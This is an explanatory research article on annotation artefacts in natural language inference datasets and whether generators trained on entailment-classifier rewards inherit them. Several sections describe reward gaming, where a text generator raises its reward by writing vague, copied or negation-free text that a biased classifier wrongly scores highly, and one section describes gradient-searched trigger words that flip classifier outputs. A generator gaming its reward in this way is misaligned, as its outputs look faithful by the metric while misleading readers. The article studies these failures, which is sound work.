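# How artefacts in natural language inference datasets reach text generators trained on entailment scores

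## Entailment classifiers and the generators trained on their scores

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Researchers built the first large NLI datasets to test how well models understand sentences. Developers of summarisers and question-answering systems later began to score their systems' output with classifiers trained on those datasets, since a faithful summary, for example, should follow from the article it summarises. Some then trained their systems to raise that score.

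People wrote the hypotheses in the natural language inference datasets to order, and their writing habits left annotation artefacts, which are regularities that predict the label but don't come from the relation between the two texts. A classifier can learn these regularities, and a text generator trained to raise the classifier's scores might then learn to reproduce them.

### Three labels and three datasets

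The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", so the pair is labelled entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so its label is neutral.

These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave the online workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), as described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, so each new caption was written to fit a label chosen in advance. About 2,500 workers contributed to a corpus of 570,152 pairs.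 The new captions, called hypotheses, averaged 8.3 words, against 14.1 for the original captions. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label afresh, and in 98% of those cases at least three of the five labels agreed. This is a good check on whether the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether the wording of a hypothesis gives its label away.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. It used the same method but took its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government reports and fiction. The premise is still usually one sentence, and a worker still writes one hypothesis per label.

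For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed each writer a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and kept trying until the model failed or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked the hypotheses it had misclassified. Three rounds against successively stronger models produced 162,865 training pairs.

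Most training pairs in Adversarial NLI (ANLI) are not hard cases, despite the dataset's name. The training set includes attempts that the model classified correctly, whose labels nobody verified, and only about one hypothesis in ten was a confirmed model error. The models had learned from SNLI and MNLI, so writers earned bonuses for avoiding whatever patterns the models had learned from those datasets. This could have left ANLI with fewer artefacts or only with different ones.

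In all three datasets, a person writes the hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance. Researchers usually measure the traces this leaves with a hypothesis-only classifier, which predicts the label without seeing the premise. With three equally common labels, guessing would be right a third of the time. Any accuracy above that comes from the wording of the hypothesis alone.

### From sentence pairs to summaries

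An entailment classifier is a model trained on such pairs to output the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. It can also take texts other than captions as input. If the premise is a news article and the hypothesis is a summary, the output is an entailment score for the summary.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) argue in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that the source should entail everything in the summary. Under that rule, a neutral sentence is as much an error as a contradictory one, because a summary should not add details that the article does not contain. The classifiers had learned from pairs of sentences rather than longer texts, so Falke and colleagues split both the article and the summary into sentences, gave each summary sentence the score of its best match in the article, and averaged those scores.

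Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, scored summaries against their full documents with a classifier trained on MNLI. They conceded that the classifier was not optimal for this purpose, but its scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness better than any other measure they tried. The rank correlation was 0.43, against less than 0.2 for ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written reference summary. They warned that a system could score highly by copying an article's first sentence, which always follows from the article, even when that sentence is a poor summary.

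Later work relied on a result from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022). The paper gathered eleven datasets in which people had marked texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source, and compared twelve automatic measures on them. One was a classifier the team made by fine-tuning T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on ANLI. Its average ROC AUC over nine of the datasets was 81.5, narrowly the best of any single measure. ROC AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the classifier scores a randomly drawn consistent text above a randomly drawn inconsistent one; random scoring would get 50. The classifier's results ranged from 72.7 on one set of dialogue responses to 89.4 on one set of news summaries.

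The wrong text scores higher in nearly one comparison out of five. That is a respectable result for evaluation but a problem for training, because training a generator towards high scores will also push it towards those mistakes.

### Reranking and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the score is reranking. The generator writes several candidates, the classifier scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates can be alternative outputs from one system, as with Falke and colleagues, or the outputs of four different summarisers, as in a test by Maynez and colleagues. Reranking does not change the generator, so a biased classifier can affect which text is chosen but cannot make the generator write in a new style.

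The same method works on other parts of a system. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) uses an entailment score to choose which of fifty retrieved passages to present as evidence for an answer. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses the score during generation, to guide a search through a tree of possible answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy writes a text, and the classifier's score is used as the reward. The policy's parameters are then updated to make the choices that led to high-reward texts more likely and those that led to low-reward texts less likely, and the cycle repeats. The classifier compares the output only with its source, so training needs no human-written summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers this way in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement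 Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*.

Training a generator on entailment scores is riskier than using them for reranking because the effects of training accumulate. Each update shifts what the policy tends to write, and the classifier then scores the shifted output, so a slight preference in the classifier can add up to a marked change in style. This is called reward gaming when the reward rises because the policy produces undesirable patterns that the classifier wrongly scores highly.

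The standard safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training and compare the probabilities that the policy and the copy give to each word the policy chooses. The more the policy favours words that the copy rates as unlikely, the more the penalty reduces the reward. An entailment score does not measure fluency or relevance, but the frozen copy already produces fluent and relevant summaries, and staying close to it preserves those qualities.

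But the penalty measures only how far the generator has moved from the frozen copy of the starting model. Removing an invented name and switching to a vague phrase receive the same penalty if the frozen copy assigns them equally low probability. Amplifying a habit that the starting model already has also adds little penalty.

Developers still train on scores of this kind. *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses a frozen NLI model to calculate part of its reward, as the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) applies an NLI reward to medical reasoning and includes checks for vague hedging and copying from the evidence. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported as an established reward for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

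### What human raters judge

Human readers have to judge whether a high score means what developers want it to mean, and their answer depends on what they are asked. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a framework called "attributable to identified sources", which much of the later work adopted in some form. Raters answer yes or no to whether all of the information in the text is interpretable, and then to whether the source fully supports all of it. They answer the first question before seeing the source, because readers who have the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the text.

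The running example is a dialogue about the musician George Harrison. Asked how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a system replies "he was 25 years old". This reply makes a definite claim only when read with the preceding questions. A passage that dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968 supports the claim, even though it never mentions his age. A text passes the working test if it would still be accurate with "according to the article" in front of it.

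Raters apply the test strictly. Misleading wording, missing context or one slightly altered detail makes the whole text unattributable. Raters do not consider whether the text is relevant or repetitive, or whether the source is right, so a dull summary with almost no content can pass.

Attribution judgements and NLI labels look alike but follow different instructions. The writers of SNLI and MNLI worked from the premise "and what you know about the world", while attribution raters are told to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. If a summary adds a true and well-known fact that the article leaves out, an attribution rater must reject it, but the NLI instructions leave its status open. Some false acceptances, which are texts that a classifier labels entailed and human raters label unsupported, may therefore reflect two definitions of support rather than artefacts.

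### Two classifiers under one name

Roit et al. and Bohnet et al. both credit their classifier to Honovich et al. and describe it as a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, but they report different training data. Roit et al. say it was trained on ANLI. Bohnet et al. list six other datasets: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia), VitaminC (claims paired with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit), PAWS (sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning) and SciTail (built from science exam questions).

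These are two different models. According to Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture* page, which documents the version that Google released to the public, the developers trained it in a similar way to the classifier in *TRUE*, but on those six datasets "instead of ANLI". The commit history of Google's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture* (2022) shows that the first upload was on 7 December 2022, eight months after *TRUE* appeared. Roee Aharoni and Jonathan Herzig, who both co-wrote *TRUE*, trained the classifiers for Bohnet and colleagues' study, and Aharoni released the public one, according to that paper's contributions note.

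The model's page asks users to cite the *TRUE* paper, which explains the confusion. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) also describes the original model as a T5-XXL (another name for the 11-billion-parameter size) trained on ANLI. Aharoni is also an author of the paper by Roit and colleagues, so there is little reason to doubt what that paper reports about the reward it used.

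Findings about artefacts in SNLI and MNLI bear directly on the mixture model because it was trained on both. The ANLI model's fine-tuning data contain no pairs from either corpus. The two corpora could still influence it through the models that ANLI's writers were trying to fool, but that connection is much weaker. The average of 81.5 does not carry over to the mixture model, which was trained on data from FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, three of the eleven collections in *TRUE*.

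### From dataset to generator

In their discussion of limitations, Roit and colleagues state that the NLI model passes the biases and regularities of its training set into the summaries. As evidence, they point to the gap between the entailment score and human attribution judgements. That gap shows that the classifier accepts texts that people reject, but it does not show that regularities in the dataset are the reason.

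Causes other than dataset artefacts can produce similar text. "There are animals outdoors" is a safer claim than "Two dogs are running through a field" because it is true in more situations. Training on even a perfect classifier's scores would still favour short, vague statements, because they are easier to support. When a generator copies an article's first sentence as its summary, the classifier is right that the article entails it. The fault lies with the training objective, which leaves out what readers want from a summary.

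Showing that a generator has inherited an artefact requires evidence for four claims. First, the dataset contains a regularity that predicts the label. Second, the classifier trained on that dataset has a matching bias. Third, this bias makes the classifier score text with the regularity higher than equally well-supported text without it. Fourth, the generator produces more text with the regularity after being trained on the classifier's scores than it did before.

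## What annotators left in SNLI and MNLI

SNLI's 2,500 workers wrote about 230 hypotheses each on average, and the 387 people whom Williams and colleagues hired for MNLI wrote more than 1,100 each. At that volume, a writer benefits from a quick formula for each label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an SNLI example of three such recipes. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out who the people are and turns an exact number into a minimum. The neutral hypothesis keeps the woman and her sticks but adds a purpose, "to help provide for her family". For the contradiction, the worker added a "not", writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

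The instructions may have suggested some of these recipes. In SNLI's example about the two dogs, the entailment is more general than the caption and drops the number, and the neutral hypothesis adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think that this example primed the workers, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Workers also reused the couch from the example's contradiction. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that 81% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "couch" in their sample were contradictions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that bias in crowdsourced language datasets in general starts with the instructions.

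### Predicting the label without the premise

To measure how well a hypothesis's wording alone predicts its label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. They used fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from other genres. Always choosing the most common label would score between 34% and 36%.

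These figures include labels that were correct by chance. If a classifier could determine the label for some hypotheses and chose at random among the three labels for the rest, it would score 67% on SNLI by determining about half the labels, and 54% on MNLI by determining about 30%. Real classifiers don't divide hypotheses so neatly, but these estimates give a better idea of how much the wording reveals than raw accuracy does.

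The result also holds for classifiers other than fastText. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural classifier in concurrent work, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Proebsting and Poliak got 72% with BERT, a pretrained language model. A small pretrained model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% when also given the premise.

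### Words that go with a label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the probability that a word and a label occur together, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are their separate probabilities. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses for each of three labels, and "outdoors" occurs in 2,400 entailments, 300 neutral hypotheses and 300 contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, each label would have 1,000 of these 3,000 hypotheses. Entailment has 2.4 times that number, so the word's score for entailment is the natural logarithm of 2.4, which is 0.88. Contradiction has 0.3 times that number, which gives a score of −1.20. An unrelated word would score 0 for every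 label.

Rare words distort the measure. A word that occurs only once, in an entailment, would score 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) and so rank above "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of each word with each label. In the example, this lowers the score of "outdoors" only slightly, to 0.82, but lowers that of the word that occurs once to 0.01.

A simpler measure is the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label. In the example, 80% of the occurrences of "outdoors" have the entailment label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) calculated these shares for the real training sets. The table gives some of the highest among reasonably common words.

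| Label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors (79%), instrument (74%), animal (69%) | Yes (54%), various (54%) |
| Neutral | vacation (91%), winning (90%), favorite (89%) | addition (70%), also (69%), locals (66%) |
| Contradiction | Nobody (99.7%), No (96%), cats (93%) | None (85%), refused (81%), never (79%) |

Workers wrote entailments by making the premise less specific. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also changed exact numbers to "some", "at least" or "various", and men and women to people or humans. In MNLI, "some", "something" and "sometimes" are among the five words Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of entailment.

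Workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a plausible detail that the premise did not support. Typical additions include adjectives such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", and superlatives such as "first", "favorite" and "most". Workers also added reasons and purposes, so "because" is a sign of a neutral hypothesis. Liu and colleagues found that 78% of the MNLI hypotheses containing "because he was" are neutral.

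Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Workers also contradicted captions without using negation. Most photographs show people doing something, so saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any of them. Three of the ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction in Poliak and colleagues' list refer to sleep. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that cats are common in contradictions because so many photographs show dogs.

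The entailment words in MNLI are much weaker signals than the contradiction words. "Various" raises the chance of entailment from a third to about a half, while "never" raises the chance of contradiction to nearly four-fifths. A hypothesis in MNLI therefore looks entailed largely because it lacks the marks of the other two labels. When a classifier rates generated text, its probabilities for the three labels add up to one. If leaving out a "never" lowers the probability of contradiction, the probability of entailment can rise even if the source supports the text no better.

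A phrase can predict the label better than a single word. In SNLI, 96% of the hypotheses that contain "A", two other words and then "outdoors" at the end are entailments, compared with 79% for "outdoors" alone. But Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most predictive words they found are not very frequent, and Proebsting and Poliak found that a classifier limited to the ten most informative words barely beat the most-common-label baseline on SNLI. A classifier trained on these data is more likely to learn many weak cues than one crude rule.

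### Length and borrowed words

Bowman and colleagues noticed while building SNLI that workers kept their hypotheses about as short as they could while still making the label clear. Length also depends on the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of entailments have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. About half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments, and half of those with twelve or more are neutral. The lengths differ because workers often wrote entailments by removing detail from the premise and neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose.

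Length predicts entailment much less well in MNLI than in SNLI. In a sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found average hypothesis lengths of 11.4 words for entailment, 12.5 for neutral and 11.0 for contradiction. The SNLI pattern even reverses among long hypotheses. Williams and colleagues report that entailment is the most common label for MNLI hypotheses of more than 20 words, at 42%. A classifier trained on MNLI is therefore unlikely to favour text just because it is short.

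The quickest way to write an entailment is to delete part of the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, against 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and contradictions. Since the labels are equally common, a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words has about a 96% chance of being an entailment. Such hypotheses make up only about 3% of SNLI, but a milder form of the pattern appears in the MNLI sample, where the average entailment has 4.5 words that are not in the premise, the average contradiction 5.8 and the average neutral hypothesis 7.2.

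A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this regularity because it never sees the premise, so its accuracy does not measure all the artefacts left by the writing method. A classifier that sees both texts can learn the regularity and may rely on the lexical overlap heuristic, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words.

### Ten datasets and the cause of the artefacts

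Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets, which differ in where their hypotheses came from. The table shows the percentage accuracy of always choosing the most common label and of the hypothesis-only classifier.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
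| SciTail | Exam questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Automatic systems generated them | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | One word swapped for a possible paraphrase | 57.5 | 61.1 |
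| DPR | A pronoun replaced by a person or thing it might refer to | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains relative to the baseline were by far on SNLI and MNLI, the only two whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a label. Among the other eight, Poliak and colleagues saw no clear relation between the method of construction and the result. MPE is the most useful comparison because its texts come from the same collection of photo captions as SNLI's, but its hypotheses are simplified captions of the same photograph or a different one, and people judged each pair afterwards. The hypothesis-only classifier gained nothing over the baseline on MPE, though MPE is also much smaller, with 10,000 pairs, so the classifier had less to learn from.

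A high score on this test does not always mean that the data contain artefacts. In SPR, the classifier used knowledge about the world to tell that "Experts were sentient" was likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" false. In FN+, it seems to have picked up on grammar, since swapping in an unsuitable word often broke the sentence. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those that it correctly called not entailed. These grammatical errors are an artefact because they come from how the data were made.

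In 2020, Bowman and colleagues tested the effect of the writing task itself. They had professional annotators write 8,500 pairs by the MNLI method and 8,500 by each of four variants. The MNLI method reproduced the usual associations between words and labels. When annotators instead started from an editable copy of the premise in each text box, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no new strong link replaced it. Many annotators worked on several variants, so the change in the task is a better explanation than a change of writers.

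Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to three language models instead of crowd workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, against 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 44,500 contradictions. A classifier trained only on human-written SNLI hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own. The models may have seen SNLI in training, though their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises. They also copied words from the prompt, such as "catch" from the example with the stick, which became a give-away word for neutral hypotheses written by Llama 2. These artefacts can therefore arise without careless crowd workers.

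Poliak and colleagues recommended that every new dataset come with a hypothesis-only result, and some developers now provide one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21 to 29 without the premise, compared with 33 for random guessing.

### How far full classifiers rely on the artefacts

A classifier that sees both the premise and the hypothesis could ignore the artefacts. To find out whether such classifiers do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong classifiers of the time that were trained on both texts. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and those for MNLI are for the genres in MNLI's training data.

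| Classifier | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI easy | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the three classifiers rely heavily on artefacts. The gap between easy and hard examples is large, but hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, and they probably include mislabelled pairs. The classifiers must also have used the premise, since they got most hard examples right and the hypothesis-only classifier gets all of them wrong by definition. The gap is smaller for stronger models but still present. On a stricter split by Liu and colleagues, in which every tell-tale phrase in a hard example points to a wrong label, the pretrained model RoBERTa scored 98.9% on easy SNLI examples and 75.8% on hard ones, while an older classifier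 scored 97.2% and 58.9%.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a more direct test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs whose label a simple model had guessed correctly and rewrote only the premise, so that a different label became right. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was a contradiction until they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa mostly switched to the new one, with at least 76% accuracy on five of the six possible label changes.

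The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. These hypotheses were worded like neutral ones, but the new premise supported them. There were only 50 such pairs, and added details such as a person's motives may be hard to establish from any premise. Still, if this pattern is general, a generator would lose reward for stating a purpose or reason even when its source gives one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on the hypothesis alone, depending on the task and the data.

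### What an artefact-following generator would write

The individual examples are still correct. A dog is an animal, and a woman who takes no money for her sticks is not selling them. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the problem is in the distribution, which contains too many entailments of one kind and too few of others. Too few entailed hypotheses contain "never" or "because" for a classifier to learn that such sentences can also follow from a premise. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that deleting the easy examples could create new artefacts and remove accurate information about meaning.

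A summariser that followed only the entailment regularities would write short, general text, with vague quantities and few descriptive adjectives. It would avoid negation, reasons and purposes, and take most of its words from the source. Suppose an article reports that a council voted to close the Elm Street library because its roof is unsafe, and that the library will not reopen before spring. The summariser might write "Some people voted on a library".

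Only part of this profile would be good evidence that a generator has inherited artefacts. Even a perfect classifier would reward short, general or copied text, so those features are weak evidence. But it would not penalise "The library will not reopen before spring", which follows from the article as surely as the fact that the council voted. Nor would it penalise a mention of the unsafe roof, which the article gives as the reason. If training on entailment scores makes a generator drop negations and reasons that its sources state faster than it drops other content of the same length, artefacts are a likely cause.

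## Word overlap and trigger words in trained classifiers

A generator can exploit a bias that a classifier learned from SNLI or MNLI only by writing text that scores higher because of that bias. If a classifier marks down every hypothesis containing "nobody", a generator that hardly ever writes the word has little to exploit. Generators can gain more from a classifier that favours words from the premise, because they can nearly always use more of their source's words.

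### Three heuristics about shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three shortcuts that a classifier could use instead of relying on what a sentence means. Each gives the right answer for some sentence pairs and the wrong one for others.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
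| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

The three heuristics are nested, because a complete clause in the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise. A classifier that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore make all three kinds of mistake.

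In MNLI, these heuristics usually give the right label. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label. The counts were 1,274 and 72 where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and 1,004 and 58 where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. A classifier that followed the heuristics would label 89% to 95% of these pairs correctly, depending on the heuristic.

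The 261 exceptions do little to train a classifier out of the lexical overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could learn a separate rule for missing negations and keep the heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions in a training set of 392,702 pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any dataset written by crowd workers has a similar shortage of exceptions.

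Part of this regularity is logically sound. Deleting an adjective usually leaves a sentence that the original entails, as when "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" becomes "Tourists helped the lawyer". The artefact is that the datasets contain too few pairs in which deleting or rearranging words produces a sentence that the original does not entail.

### The HANS test

To check whether classifiers had adopted the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a classifier could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded unlikely. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least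 50 times in each grammatical pattern the test needed.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would be right half the time. McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on MNLI: the Decomposable Attention Model, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence; and BERT. All four were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis, but when it did not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

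BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, did better than the other models on some templates. These are some of its results on pairs where the right answer is non-entailment.

| Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% |
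| The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 6% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | 8% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 22% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 50% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | 0% |

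BERT got every pair right when the hypothesis correctly turned a passive sentence into an active one, and every pair wrong when the hypothesis reversed who did what. It was evidently labelling all of them as entailment.

HANS is harder for people than MNLI, but people do not make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists 97%, and the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. BERT's design is unlikely to be the cause, since earlier work had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI, and adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data removed most of the errors.

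The rows with "probably", "said that" and "unless" are the most worrying for summarisation, because news articles contain many attributed claims and conditions. If an article reports that a company said its drug saves lives, the summary "The drug saves lives" is shorter and uses only the article's words, but the article doesn't support it. A classifier with BERT's errors would usually accept that summary.

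### Newer classifiers and language models

The near-zero scores of 2019 no longer hold for classifiers in general. For *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each and tested them on HANS. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent on the pairs where each heuristic fails.

| Heuristic | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 | 80.5 |
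| Subsequence | 1.4 | 30.2 |
| Constituent | 5.3 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa usually detects when a hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. But it still labels most hypotheses as entailed when they copy a whole phrase or clause from a premise that does not support them. This weakness matters more for summarisation than a weakness on rearranged words would if summarisers shorten sentences more often than they rearrange them.

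HANS consists of artificial sentences, so a low score on it does not measure how much shared words matter for ordinary pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava measured this by having GPT-4o rewrite MNLI pairs to share fewer words while keeping the same relation. A second language model checked that each rewrite kept its label, and in a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had done so. Reducing the overlap lowered the average predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how the researchers defined overlap. Removing negation words from hypotheses lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

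These figures are upper limits, because a rewrite often removed several cues at once. Still, both classifiers relied on overlap and negation in every training run. But the pattern most strongly tied to a label in MNLI, a premise with a word like "always" and a hypothesis with a word like "never", had no reliable effect on either classifier. A regularity in a dataset is therefore not enough to show that a classifier trained on it has a matching bias.

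Models larger than BERT and RoBERTa also show signs of these shortcuts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Its training method raised their accuracy on HANS mainly on non-entailed pairs, so ordinary fine-tuning had left errors there. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B tended to do worse on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared less text. These pairs also tended to be longer, so overlap may not be the cause.

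*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models and several smaller fine-tuned classifiers on pairs with the nouns removed, which should make most pairs very hard to judge. The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. If a model that normally scores 90% kept half of its above-chance performance, it would score about 62% without the nouns.

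The models might have memorised MNLI, but the study found no link between signs of memorisation and performance on inputs without nouns. On 368 newly written pairs, all eight language models kept more of their performance on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs without its cues. How much word overlap contributes is still an open question, as is whether models that reason before answering generally have the same weakness.

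Word overlap can still help predict the labels in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* tested a rule that labels the pairs with the most shared words as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the fewest as neutral. Bowman and colleagues' sample of MNLI pairs would suggest the same order. The rule reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the hard version of the dataset.

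### Trigger words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for single words, which they called triggers, that change a classifier's answer when placed in front of any hypothesis. They started by choosing a target label, such as contradiction for pairs whose correct label is entailment, and putting "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of SNLI pairs.

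A classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search calculated how the classifier's loss, which measures how far its output is from the target label, would change with small changes to the trigger's embedding. It then used this gradient to estimate the effect of every other word in the vocabulary:

$$\underset{e' \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\min}\; (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} L$$

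Here $e$ is the embedding of the current trigger, $e'$ that of a possible replacement, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of all word embeddings and $L$ the average loss over the batch. The formula is an approximation, so the search tried the 40 most promising words, kept the best and repeated this with another batch.

Putting the trigger word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. It also cut the accuracy of a third classifier, which the search for triggers had not used, from 90.88% to 0.50%. Triggers need not be negations, since "championship" made the Decomposable Attention Model label 98% of entailed pairs neutral.

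Most of the triggers are words that already predict a label in SNLI. "Nobody" has the highest pointwise mutual information with contradiction of any word, and all ten contradiction triggers that Wallace and colleagues list are in the top 3%. They also found effective triggers without the search, by taking high-ranking words straight from the dataset. One of these words, "tv", was enough on its own to cut the Decomposable Attention Model's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.45%.

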